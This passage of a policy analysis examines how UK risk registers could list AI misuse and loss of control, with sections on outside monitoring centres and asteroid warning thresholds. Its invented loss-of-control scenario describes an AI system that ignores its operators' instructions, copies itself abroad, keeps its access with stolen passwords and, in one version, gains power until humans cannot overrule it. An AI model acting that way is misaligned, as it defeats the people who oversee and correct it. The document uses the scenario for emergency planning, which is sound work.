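This works best when a listed risk already has money and specialists, as the biological security programme does. According to Hansard, the government is putting £1.83 billion into a network of national biosecurity centres and has begun using a "biothreats radar" for real-time data on biological incidents. It is also trying new ways to monitor the near-term convergence of AI and biology. If AI made it easier to design a dangerous pathogen, officials who already work on pathogens would be well placed to notice.

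The scoring system records the change less well. Suppose AI raised the chance of a destructive attack on a water company from 6% to 24% over two years. The attack would be four times as likely, but its likelihood score would still be 4.

Scoring each risk separately can also hide a shared cause. Suppose five different infrastructure attacks each have a 10% chance of happening over two years. If they are independent, the chance of all five happening is 1 in 100,000. If one group could use the same AI tool to carry out all of them, the chance could be as high as 10%. The scores would be the same in both cases, and five departments could each have a plan that is adequate for one attack but relies on help from the other four departments.

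#### AI misuse as its own entry

An entry for AI misuse would overlap with the existing entries for cyber and biological attacks. But the register has grouped attacks by method before. The 2023 edition had separate entries for explosive devices and marauding attacks in public places, and for a malicious drone incident.

A sensible test for giving a method of attack its own entry is whether it changes the response. A hostile drone over an airport calls for equipment and legal powers that a bomb threat doesn't. After most cyber attacks, a water company would isolate and restore the same machines whether a person or an AI system had written the malware. AI misuse would pass the test if responders needed something unusual, such as a way to get an AI developer to cut off the attacker's access within an hour. It would also pass if attacks became so fast or numerous that the usual teams couldn't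 keep up. In that case, though, officials might do better to add one entry for simultaneous attacks on several sectors, which would apply whatever tools the attackers used.

#### Loss of control as its own entry

Loss of control differs from both because nobody has to intend harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) discusses the threat from AI in terms of capability, intent and control. British assessors of deliberate attacks score an attacker's intent and capability, but they have no score for control.

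Assessors would therefore probably class loss of control over AI as an accident. The register already includes accidents with dangerous technology, such as the release of a hazardous pathogen from a laboratory, so a risk can be listed even if no enemy is behind it.

The classification would affect the score, because likelihood is measured over two years for attacks and five years for accidents. An AI-driven outage with a constant 2% chance of happening each year would have about a 4% chance over two years and 9.6% over five. It would score 3 for likelihood if a criminal had directed the AI system and 4 if nobody had.

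### A loss-of-control scenario in register form

The draft scenario below is invented and deliberately less severe than those behind fears of human extinction. A company uses an AI system to maintain software for several data-centre operators. After an update, the system starts blocking instructions from the company's staff, copies itself to rented computers abroad and uses stolen passwords to keep its access. Efforts to remove it disrupt payments, hospital records and communications for ten days. Full recovery takes four months.

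| Field | Draft entry | Can an official fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead department | DSIT | Provisionally, since it already keeps the AI risk register |
| Type and time window | Accident, five years | Yes |
| Likelihood | 1 to 4 | Only as a wide range |
| Deaths | At least as many as in a data-centre attack (up to 200) | Roughly, by borrowing from that entry |
| Economic cost | Hundreds of millions of pounds or more | Roughly, in the same way |
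| Response capabilities | Technical staff, contact with the developer, manual backups, authority to disconnect machines | Partly |
| Recovery | Restore services, then confirm that no copy of the system is still running | The first half only |
| Confidence | Low | Yes |

Most of the completed fields describe what would happen to hospitals, banks and phone networks. Officials understand these consequences because other emergencies cause them too. The figures for deaths and costs come from the new data infrastructure entry and are probably too low, because the invented system affects several operators at once.

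Likelihood is much harder to estimate. Smaller incidents in which AI systems exceed their instructions could help, but they aren't enough to work out how often one would grow into a national emergency. Forecasters in the tournament described earlier estimated the chance of human extinction, which is far worse than this scenario. Someone who accepted the AI experts' median forecast, and thought that most of the danger came from loss of control, would have to put the chance of an event at least this bad above about 0.2% over five years. That figure is a rough minimum for the whole class of events, and the forecast doesn't set a maximum. A superforecaster's minimum would be about ten times lower.

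The most useful gaps are in the response fields. Someone would need the authority to order a data centre to disconnect its customers, possibly including hospitals, before anyone was certain what had gone wrong. The developer might be in another country and hard to reach because of the time difference. Investigators would need a way to confirm that the system was gone, which is hard if it can copy itself. Departments could work on these problems in a one-day discussion exercise without agreeing on how likely such an event is.

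In another version of the scenario, nobody manages to remove the system, and it keeps acquiring computers, money and influence until people can no longer overrule it on how the country is run. The impact score is 5. The official has almost nothing to write under response capabilities, because most of the ways to prevent this have to work before the system exists. Recovery may be impossible. An official applying the reasonable worst-case rule would probably discount this version as highly unlikely and leave it out of the entry.

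Officials would therefore probably write an entry for loss of control that describes something much like a cyber attack, because that is the version they can complete. The entry would still be useful, but it could repeat the mistake made before Covid-19, when planners modelled all pandemics on influenza. A criminal behind a cyber attack usually wants money and stops once paid. Responders who assumed an AI system would do the same might negotiate or wait when they needed to disconnect it immediately.

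### How assessments elsewhere compare

The United States gives AI a prominent place but doesn't use a similar matrix. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, divided its March 2026 assessment into homeland threats, technological challenges and other threats (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). AI and quantum computing are the critical technologies in the second group. ODNI (2026) expects both to significantly affect national security.

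Loss of control would be easy to miss in the American assessment for two reasons. The assessment covers threats over the coming year, a shorter period than Britain uses for accidents. ODNI also describes the job of intelligence as giving early warning of changes in adversaries' intent and capabilities, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control isn't an adversary in the usual sense. But American intelligence officials can describe AI as an important threat without inventing a likelihood score for it.

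Other European methods would change the result. Dutch assessors keep impact and likelihood separate, so they could record that loss of control might be catastrophic even though its probability is very uncertain. A Swiss or Dutch impact score could also distinguish the ten-day outage in the draft from a national disaster on the scale of Covid-19, while in Britain both could score 5. None of these scales would distinguish a disaster like Covid-19 from human extinction.

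Britain's treatment of AI shares some of the weakness of Norway's single sentence on volcanic cooling. The Chronic Risks Analysis mentions biological weapons and an arms race in a few words each, and a reader could mistake these mentions for an assessment of extreme outcomes.

### The case for keeping loss of control off the acute list

Jarvis gave no reason to leave AI out of the register, so the arguments for doing so have to come from how the register works and what specialists disagree about.

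The most obvious difficulty in writing an AI scenario is that experts disagree about what would happen. The Federation of American Scientists describes three views of how AI will develop and explains why their supporters disagree. One expert may expect a system to fail in ways that its developers can quickly correct, while another may expect it to hide its intentions for years. Only some experts would accept any single scenario, and planners across the country would prepare for whichever version the responsible department happened to choose.

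The probability is contested too, even among people whose job is to judge threats. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a project that surveys policymakers, military planners and technical experts on AI timelines and the probability of loss of control. A British assessor could use evidence like this, but it measures beliefs about an event nobody has observed, so many respondents could share the same mistake. The assessor should also examine the wording of the questions, because the project's partner, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI.

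Another good practical argument for leaving AI out of the national register is that the register is meant for people who plan for emergencies. The UK government removed chronic risks from it in 2023 to make it more usable for them. A council's emergency planner can arrange shelter for flooded households but can't make an AI system safer. AISI and the researchers it funds can try, and they don't need an entry in the register to do so. If most of the useful work is prevention, DSIT's own register may be the right place for the risk.

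Finally, the country may already be preparing for the consequences. If losing control of an AI system would mainly cause power cuts and communications failures, existing entries cover much of the response.

### The case for including it

DSIT's scenarios weaken the objection that no AI scenario exists. They may be bad, and experts may dislike them, but officials could submit them to the independent panels that already review every other entry in the register. Disagreement among panel members would be informative, and officials could use it to write variations on the scenarios.

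Uncertainty about likelihood doesn't rule out an entry either. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government's assessment of the new digital outage risk puts its likelihood anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. Each range covers three of the five bands on its scale. Loss of control is even more uncertain, because nobody has a comparable national event to learn from, whereas the digital entry draws on the 2024 outage. But officials evidently thought the digital entry was worth publishing despite its wide ranges, so they need a better reason than uncertainty to exclude loss of control.

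AISI and DSIT already work on the problem, which is a reason not to duplicate their research, but it doesn't settle whether the country needs a plan for responding. AISI could do excellent research on whether AI systems can evade control while the country still had no agreed way to disconnect one. Narayan's failure to name a coordination mechanism is the best public evidence that an entry would add something. An acute entry would require the government to identify a lead department and the capabilities it needed.

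Planning for common consequences would help with hospitals and power cuts, but not with the problems specific to losing control of an AI system. Engineers restoring a network might have to stop the AI from reading their emails and undoing their repairs, which they don't have to worry about after a storm. Loss of control therefore calls for general capability plus a small amount of specific planning, much like severe space weather.

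The weakest argument for including AI is that an entry would reduce existential risk. The reasonable worst-case rule would probably exclude the existential version of AI risk, and local responders could do little about it. A department that took that version seriously would do better to use an unscored extreme case, as described earlier, to decide on prevention. An entry for the milder version might do some harm if ministers took it as proof that they had dealt with the whole problem.

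The arguments for including the milder version are stronger, however. Writing the entry would take a few officials some time, and it would expose practical gaps that could be fixed cheaply. The best argument against including it is that the scenario might be wrong, but officials can reduce that risk by writing more than one scenario.

Officials also wouldn't need to add a standalone risk. They could list loss of control over AI as a linked scenario under digital resilience failure and use that entry's figures for the damage to services. They could then add only what is different: an AI system that resists removal, a developer who may be abroad, and a decision about who can order machines to be disconnected.

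## Leaving a risk to outside monitors

When officials leave a very unlikely catastrophe out of the risk register, university researchers often study it. The British government once wrote that it expected them to do so, though only in a consultation paper.

### What the British government said

On 13 July 2021 the UK government asked the public for views on a new resilience strategy. The Cabinet Office's consultation paper, *The National Resilience Strategy* (2021), said that some existential risks, such as a large meteor strike, were "statistically so unlikely" that planning for them might be impracticable. It added that other organisations had an important role in "monitoring these risks and indicating any changes in their likelihood", and named two of them, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the "Centre for Existential Risk", presumably Cambridge's Centre for the Study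 of Existential Risk (CSER).

No other government appears to have said this so plainly, but the British statement was a proposal rather than settled policy, and it was limited in scope. In the same paper, officials listed AI, nuclear and biological risks, and widespread power cuts as possible examples of catastrophic risks that require their own plans, so the paper is poor evidence that Britain decided to leave AI to academics.

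Penny Mordaunt, the minister who launched the consultation, described the relationship differently in a speech the same day. She said the government needed to "follow and understand" FHI's work on AI, hostile acts and natural disasters (Mordaunt, 2021, *Paymaster General Speech on National Resilience Strategy delivered on 13 July 2021*). The government could do that and still write its own plans.

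CSER rejected the role in the form the Cabinet Office had offered. In September 2021, Maas, Cooke and colleagues replied on the centre's behalf, in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, that the government's position wasn't tenable. They accepted that planning might be impracticable for a few hazards, such as exploding stars, but argued that these were exceptions.

The category includes hazards that differ widely in likelihood. They cite Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in a million chance of a large asteroid strike this century, or 1 in 100 million a year. That is a thousandth of the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year in the 2019 guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published. They also cite models that put the chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17% a year, more than a thousand times the limit. Over five years that comes to about 5.7%, which would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood. Many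 nuclear wars would not threaten humanity's survival, so the existential risk is lower, but it is hard to call nuclear war too unlikely to plan for.

Even the meteor example is weaker than it looks. Maas and colleagues point out that the American and European space agencies both have planetary defence programmes, which the UK Space Agency could help. CSER and FHI were also odd choices to monitor meteors, because astronomers do that work.

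Maas and colleagues then asked the government what kind of monitoring and reporting it wanted, and how it would react if a centre announced that a risk had suddenly become more likely. The UK Government's *Public Response to Resilience Strategy* (2021) summarised the 385 responses received but answered neither question.

Later statements suggest that the government wanted to keep more of the work itself. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), a reply to the House of Lords committee, said that the government already monitored the country's preparedness through regular horizon scanning and commissioned expert advice "where appropriate". The UK Government's Resilience Framework of December 2022 promised clear ownership of all risks, including catastrophic ones, by 2030. Its commitment for 2025 was to clarify responsibilities for each risk in the NSRA,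 which could leave out hazards excluded from the NSRA because they fall below its entry limit.

Outside experts have a formal route into the process. Abena Oppong-Asare (2025) said in *Emergencies*, a written answer to an MP, that experts challenged the NSRA through a refreshed Expert Advisory Programme. But reviewing officials' scenarios is a different job from monitoring a hazard for which officials have no scenario.

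For most existential risks, outsiders have to infer the division of labour between government and academics from what the public register omits. Officials may be doing classified work on some of the missing hazards, but nobody outside government can tell which.

### What a monitoring centre does

CSER studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It monitors them mostly by asking experts structured questions, reading other people's research and writing up the results for governments. It has no equivalent of the Met Office's round-the-clock watch for solar storms.

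Maas and colleagues describe several of CSER's methods. To study critical systems that keep changing, such as ecosystems, its researchers use a horizon-scanning procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a form of the structured expert elicitation described earlier. For technologies such as AI and biotechnology, the centre regularly consults a deliberately varied group of experts and uses a "red team" to think of threats the others have missed.

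#### From a list of questions to a government strategy

For the 2021 paper *80 Questions for UK Biological Security*, Luke Kemp of CSER and his colleagues asked 41 experts from universities, industry and government what researchers most needed to find out about biological threats. The experts proposed 450 questions. Participants voted on them, then cut and rewrote them at a one-day workshop until 80 remained. The final questions covered subjects including pandemics, invasive species and the misuse of bioengineering.

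In their reply to the consultation, Maas and colleagues urged the government to update its Biological Security Strategy and to adopt research agendas like this one as part of carrying it out. The Cabinet Office confirmed in March 2022 that it was updating the strategy and published the new version in June 2023.

CSER deserves little of the credit for that decision. The Cabinet Office described the refresh as part of the Integrated Review, a defence and foreign policy review from March 2021, six months before CSER's submission. The Lords committee had also asked for it, and the pandemic alone would have justified it. The exercise probably had more influence on the questions officials asked once they were revising the strategy. Some of the experts worked in government, so they could have taken the questions back to their departments without anyone citing the paper.

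#### Evidence to Parliament

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) played a large part in the Lords inquiry into extreme risks. According to the centre, its executive director, Catherine Rhodes, gave evidence on biosecurity, and its academic programme manager, Simon Beard, spoke about technological risk. Shahar Avin led the centre's written submission. The committee had twelve members, according to the House of Lords, including Martin Rees, the centre's founder, and Des Browne, one of its research affiliates.

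This gave CSER a better hearing than most academics get. It also makes the committee's agreement weaker confirmation of CSER's views than agreement from an unconnected committee would be. The arrangement was not improper, since Lords committees often include specialists and members declare their interests.

Access to Parliament doesn't guarantee a change in policy. CSER published a report criticising how the government assessed risks before the 2020 register came out. Resilience First (2021), an organisation that promotes business resilience, noticed that some of the criticisms still seemed to apply to the new register. One was that officials judged likelihood over so short a period that they could neglect emerging risks. Officials later lengthened the period for accidents and natural hazards, but by then the Lords committee had pressed them on the same point.

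#### Tracking the literature

A centre also has to keep up with other people's research, which is difficult. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched two academic databases for work published up to 2024. One search for "existential risk" returned 455 documents in the first database and 244 in the second. Some of these may be irrelevant, because writers also use the phrase for threats to a particular industry. Sundaram and Mani, who both work at CSER, add that much of the field's output appears only in reports, online forums and informally shared documents, which such searches miss.

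They also found that authors in the United States and Britain produced 64.8% of the recent literature, while authors in Africa produced 1.1%. They knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that focused explicitly on these risks. A monitor that relies on this literature could be slow to notice a danger that is obvious to people elsewhere.

### The 2025 review for the United Nations

The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review as an introduction to global catastrophic risks and how institutions manage them. The review was meant to inform a UN briefing note on hazards that could be catastrophic or existential. The note came out in 2023, but the review wasn't published until May 2025, so the UN bodies must have relied on earlier drafts or on conversations with the researchers.

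Much of the review is about definitions, since researchers count different events as global catastrophes. Sundaram and Mani set the threshold at the loss of at least 10% of humanity or a change in its future course. The 1918 influenza pandemic falls short of 10%, since the highest estimate is that it killed 5.4% of the people then alive. Covid-19 killed a far smaller share. National emergency planners can therefore learn little about a catastrophe on this scale from most of the disasters they have experienced.

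The review is more useful to planners where it describes how a hazard turns into a catastrophe. In a 2018 framework by Avin and colleagues, an asteroid impact becomes a global catastrophe when nobody has the technology to prevent it, dust spreads around the world, and the loss of sunlight ruins harvests. Officials who can't stop an asteroid might still be able to protect the food supply, which would also help after a large volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Other researchers have used similar reasoning to argue that a moderate eruption could have global effects if it happened near busy shipping lanes and undersea cables.

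The centre can therefore offer governments more than the information about changes in likelihood that the Cabinet Office asked for. Maas and colleagues made this point in 2021, when they offered to help with strategies that would work even if nobody knew how likely a hazard was.

Sundaram and Mani concluded that governments and international bodies mostly manage these risks one hazard at a time. Even for nuclear and biological weapons, where the rules are relatively advanced, it is unclear whether anyone considers the most extreme scenarios. They consider it almost impossible to be certain who would have a duty to act in a global catastrophe, because none has happened under modern institutions. Judging by smaller disasters, the duty would fall mainly on national governments. A government that left such a risk to a university centre might therefore be relying on researchers who think the government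 is responsible for it.

### Reasons to rely on outside centres

University researchers can work on a danger that may be fifty years away without having to explain why they aren't working on this winter's floods instead. British officials assess the risk of accidents over the next five years and often change jobs within that time, so few of them could build up the same knowledge of a hazard that has never happened.

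Outsiders can also criticise ministers publicly. A civil servant who thought the entry limit was too high could say so in a meeting, but CSER's researchers could say so to a parliamentary committee.

Such centres cost taxpayers very little because private donors have paid for much of the field. Cremer and Kemp (2021) report in *Democratising Risk* that FHI had received more than $14 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, as well as money from Elon Musk. At recent exchange rates, $14 million would run the Met Office's space weather centre for less than two years. If nothing useful can be done about a hazard, it may deserve no more effort than that of a few researchers funded from outside government.

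### What can go wrong

The low cost has a drawback, because whoever pays can affect which risks get attention. Jaan Tallinn, who made his money in technology, co-founded CSER, and Musk was on its advisory board when Cremer and Kemp were writing. Musk has since started an AI company. A centre that is independent of ministers may still depend on people with a stake in the technology it monitors, though this doesn't show that a donor has changed a centre's findings.

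Researchers at these centres have no duty to warn anyone. Maas and colleagues wrote that their submission might not reflect the views of everyone at CSER. Academics normally don't speak for their whole centre, but this is awkward if a government relies on the centre for warnings. If two researchers thought a risk had risen sharply and three colleagues disagreed, the centre would have no obvious way to decide whether to tell the government.

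Even a clear warning could confuse officials. Sundaram and Mani contrast Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes with a 2022 estimate by Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century is as high as 1 in 6. The second figure is more than 1,600 times higher, probably mostly because it includes eruptions that humanity would survive. A minister who received both numbers without that explanation might conclude that the experts don't know how large the risk is.

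Outside researchers also can't normally see the classified NSRA. They may spend a year on a hazard that officials have already assessed, or assume that officials are handling a hazard that no official has considered. The problem is worse for deliberate attacks, because much of the evidence about intent comes from intelligence agencies. A biologist can judge whether someone could make a dangerous pathogen but is unlikely to know whether a particular group is trying to make one.

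The most serious weakness is that no official has to reply to a warning from outside monitors. CSER reasonably asked what the government would do with such a warning, and anyone who wants to rely on outside monitors should be able to answer.

#### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

A monitor that nobody in government is responsible for can close, as FHI did on 16 April 2024, less than three years after the Cabinet Office named it as one of two monitors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and it did much to establish the academic study of existential risk.

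The institute wrote in a closing statement on its website that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, barred it from raising money or hiring starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. By this account, the institute closed after a long administrative conflict with the faculty, and nobody had concluded that the risks it studied had fallen. The freeze began before the consultation, so the Cabinet Office was proposing to rely on an institute that couldn't replace researchers who left.

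The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) has closed, but its papers are still available and many of its former researchers continued their work elsewhere. While it was open, it also put proposals to Parliament. Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)* gave the Lords committee a breakdown of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years and a costed plan for reforming British risk management. FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk submitted joint evidence to MPs on the National Risk Register, so their work overlapped enough for the Centre to carry on some of FHI's.

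That overlap is the best reason to think the closure did limited damage. Many organisations study popular subjects such as AI and engineered pandemics, but there is less overlap on neglected hazards. If only two or three people in the world follow a hazard closely, their work could stop when a single grant ends.

The government has reorganised its own resilience units several times, and some have disappeared. But when it merged them into the COBR Directorate in 2025, the directorate took over their responsibilities. FHI had no formal responsibility to hand over when it closed. In its 2021 text, the Cabinet Office had not offered FHI a contract, funding or an official to report to, so no one in government had to decide who should do the monitoring instead.

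Some of the researchers had already proposed a sturdier arrangement. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer (2022) recommended a National Extreme Risks Institute to review how the government prepared for such risks and give it independent advice. The institute would send its recommendations to a chief risk officer with the power to assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. Outside experts would then have known who was supposed to act on their advice. (The Lords committee's related proposal, for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, had a wider remit.)

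### Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field

A government that relies on these centres also takes on their assumptions about what counts as a catastrophe. Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at FHI, and Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, criticised those assumptions.

Cremer and Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. They say it combines three beliefs:

- transhumanism, which values developing humans into new forms of life
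- total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing
- strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future

These beliefs affect the definition of the risk. Under Bostrom's influential definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would put a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They think few people would agree, and they are surely right.

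Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's methods. They think its leading researchers divide risks into arbitrary categories and ignore useful work from other areas of risk assessment, such as research on what makes a society vulnerable. Bostrom's two main papers had 1,046 citations between them in May 2021, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. Part of that gap is due to age, since Bostrom's papers were up to 16 years older. Cremer and Kemp worry that fear of extinction could be used to justify dangerous policies, especially if governments treat the risk as a security emergency that calls for exceptional powers.

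They recommend separating the study of how humanity might die out from the ethical question of whether that would be bad, involving a wider range of researchers, and giving the public more say over policy.

Defenders of the field can answer part of this by pointing out that nobody has to be a transhumanist or a longtermist to want to prevent human extinction, which would kill everyone alive. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit argument, for example, gives no weight to future generations. Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories provide reasons to care about extinction and that an unpopular moral view may still be correct, but they think it is risky for a whole field to depend on one.

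The field has also moved slowly in the direction they wanted. Maas and colleagues recommended citizens' assemblies on which risks the country should accept, but in the same submission they defined existential risk in Bostrom's words, which include the loss of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". By 2025, Sundaram and Mani were using a definition that mentions only extinction and the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. They describe a newer wave of research that draws on many disciplines and pays more attention to vulnerability.

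The criticism of who does the research is harder to answer, because so much of the research still comes from two countries. Cremer and Kemp call the field elitist because choosing people at random would be very unlikely to produce the group that runs it. That is also true of most scientific fields, but most don't make recommendations on behalf of all humanity.

Officials can avoid some of the problem by asking about a specific event, such as the chance that a disease will kill a tenth of the world's population by 2050. Researchers with very different values can all try to answer that question. If they are asked whether existential risk has risen, their answers may depend on whether they count technological stagnation as one.

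### Three arrangements with someone to listen

Other institutions give their experts a clearer connection to government:

| Arrangement | Who has to listen | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| University centre | Nobody | Nothing |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA and Congress | A report every ten years, additions to federal emergency plans, and an exercise |
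| UK Climate Change Committee | The government and Parliament | A published government response every year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own department | Nothing that the law specifies |

#### The American Act

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. According to Sundaram and Mani, the Act requires the government to assess risks that could seriously harm human civilisation and to account for them in national disaster planning. Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies, though Sundaram and Mani say it's unclear how Congress chose them.

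The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA are responsible for the assessment. After reporting to Congress, the government has to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to its operational plans and then test the strategy in an exercise. The Act therefore connects an expert's assessment to a plan and names the people who have to write it, which the British consultation paper didn't do.

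The department gave the assessment itself to outsiders. RAND, a research organisation that runs a centre for the department, published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024, covering asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, mainly because of hazards that people cause or influence. Like CSER, RAND couldn't order anyone to act on its findings, but the department had a legal duty to use them.

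The Act's main weakness as a form of monitoring is that it requires a new report only every ten years. That may be adequate for supervolcanoes, but not for AI. A report in late 2024 came before most of the progress that now concerns officials, and the law wouldn't require another until the 2030s. Requiring a plan also doesn't ensure that the plan is good, so the exercise may be the Act's most valuable part.

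#### The Climate Change Committee

Parliament created the Climate Change Committee through the Climate Change Act 2008. Its members are independent experts who advise on limits on greenhouse gas emissions and report to Parliament every year on the government's progress. The government must publish a response by 15 October. If it sets an emissions limit that differs from the committee's advice, it must explain why.

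The Act also covers preparing for the effects of climate change. The UK Government says it must assess the risks and then produce a national programme to address them every five years. The committee advises on the assessment and reports on the programme.

Ministers sometimes reject the committee's advice, but they must respond to it, whereas the government left CSER's two questions unanswered. The committee would also be much harder to close than FHI was, because ministers couldn't abolish it unless Parliament changed the law.

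Its method wouldn't transfer completely to existential risks. The committee can compare each year's emissions with a legal limit, but the danger from an engineered pandemic has no agreed measure and no target. The duty to respond would transfer more easily, because a minister doesn't need a measurement to explain why the government is or isn't acting.

#### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff study loss of control and how people might misuse AI. They can brief ministers directly and work with the intelligence agencies, and several companies have let them test systems before release. A university centre would struggle to get the same access.

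However, no Act of Parliament set up the institute or requires ministers to answer its findings. It isn't a regulator, and it relies largely on voluntary agreements with the companies whose systems it tests. Ministers can also redirect it. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. It continued to study loss of control, but another minister could end that work without asking Parliament.

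Having the institute inside government doesn't seem to have filled the gap in emergency planning either, judging by the ministers' answers in 2026. Even if the institute's researchers were the first to discover that an AI system could escape human control, the Cabinet Office would still need a plan for what to do next.

The institute inside government therefore has the best information, but the Climate Change Committee is the most certain to get an answer. Britain could guarantee answers to warnings about existential risks too, without a new institute or a large budget. It could name an official to receive warnings from recognised outside experts and require that official to publish a reply, or to give it privately to a parliamentary committee if the reasons were secret. If a university centre that watched a risk closed, the official would have to find someone else to watch it.

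## Setting the signals that move a risk from monitoring to planning

A government that only monitors a risk assumes it can start preparing later. That is reasonable if the warning time is longer than the time needed to prepare, and if someone has a duty to act when the signal comes. Warning time is the time between the first usable signal that the risk has grown and the event. Preparation time includes both the work and the months officials spend arguing about the signal and finding money.

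### Comparing warning time with preparation time

Suppose a fungus that destroys wheat would take at least four years to reach a country after appearing on a neighbouring continent. Inspectors survey that continent once a year, so they could notice the fungus up to a year late, which leaves three years to respond. The agriculture department needs six months to get funding and two years to breed and distribute resistant seed, so it would finish with six months to spare. If the law requires the minister to start as soon as inspectors confirm the fungus, monitoring without a plan is sensible.

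Now suppose an engineered disease would take eight weeks to spread through the country after the first infection abroad. Doctors identify it after three weeks, which leaves five, but the health department needs nine months to buy enough protective masks. Even perfect monitoring would add only three weeks, so this risk fails the test.

The department could still avoid writing a full plan by doing the slow part early. If it stockpiled the masks now and the remaining work took four weeks, five weeks of warning would be just enough.

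Monitoring in the wheat example would also fail if the inspectors published their findings but nobody had to read them. Relying on university centres had the same weakness, because no official had to answer their warnings.

### How quickly a likelihood can change

A research programme at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told the House of Lords committee that officials also need to consider the "velocity of a risk". This is how quickly a risk can go from unlikely to likely, and the programme called the failure to recognise it "a significant blind spot". Airmic, an association of insurance and risk managers, warned that organisations would be working from an outdated register unless the government updated it more often.

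The faster a risk is growing, the earlier a department has to start preparing for it. Suppose a department wants to be ready by the time a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and preparing takes two years. If the chance doubles every year, it will quadruple during the preparations, so the department should start when the chance reaches 1 in 4,000. If the chance doubles every four months, it will double six times and become 64 times higher, so the department should start at 1 in 64,000.

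That second figure is close to Britain's 2019 limit for entry to the register, 1 in 100,000. A risk growing that fast would need planning almost as soon as it was entered.

Nobody can measure the probability of a very unlikely catastrophe accurately enough to notice if it doubled. A practical trigger for planning is therefore based on something observable that tends to change early, such as how far a crop disease has spread.

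Some witnesses wanted the government to reassess risks continuously. Gideon Henderson, then chief scientific adviser at the environment department, agreed but told the Lords committee that a regular deadline was also useful because it forced people to act. A trigger can also force them to act between deadlines, when the evidence changes.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid monitoring is the clearest working example of triggers. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together astronomers and observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the space agencies that would plan a mission to deflect an asteroid. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets three thresholds:

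| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time to impact | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Above 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit | IAWN |
| Plan possible space missions | Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years | SMPAG |
| Plan on the ground | Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years | Not named |

SMPAG described the 1% warning threshold as a compromise between being alarmist and warning too late. It set the minimum object size for planning on the ground fairly low because an object only about 18 metres across did surprising damage in Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

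A telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. A month later, its estimated chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%, according to IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025). Three centres calculated the probability and compared their results before IAWN issued its first formal warning on 29 January.

IAWN's warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), put the probability of impact at 1.3% and the asteroid's likely size at 40 to 90 metres. An impact could occur somewhere between the eastern Pacific and South Asia and cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. IAWN sent the warning to SMPAG and to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passed it to national delegations.

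When SMPAG considered the asteroid in early February, nobody knew whether it was larger than 50 metres, so it was unclear whether it met the threshold for planning a mission. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), the group decided it was too early to act and kept watching. IAWN agreed to notify governments again if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in the spring.

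The probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. It had fallen below 1% by 21 February and to 0.004% two days later. IAWN gave the all-clear on 24 February in its *Final Notification* (2025).

It is normal for the estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse when an asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and that Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, covers part of it. If every point on the line is equally likely, the chance of impact is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. If further observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to almost nothing. Detlef Koschny, who chairs SMPAG, gave a similar explanation to Scientific American while the estimate was still rising.

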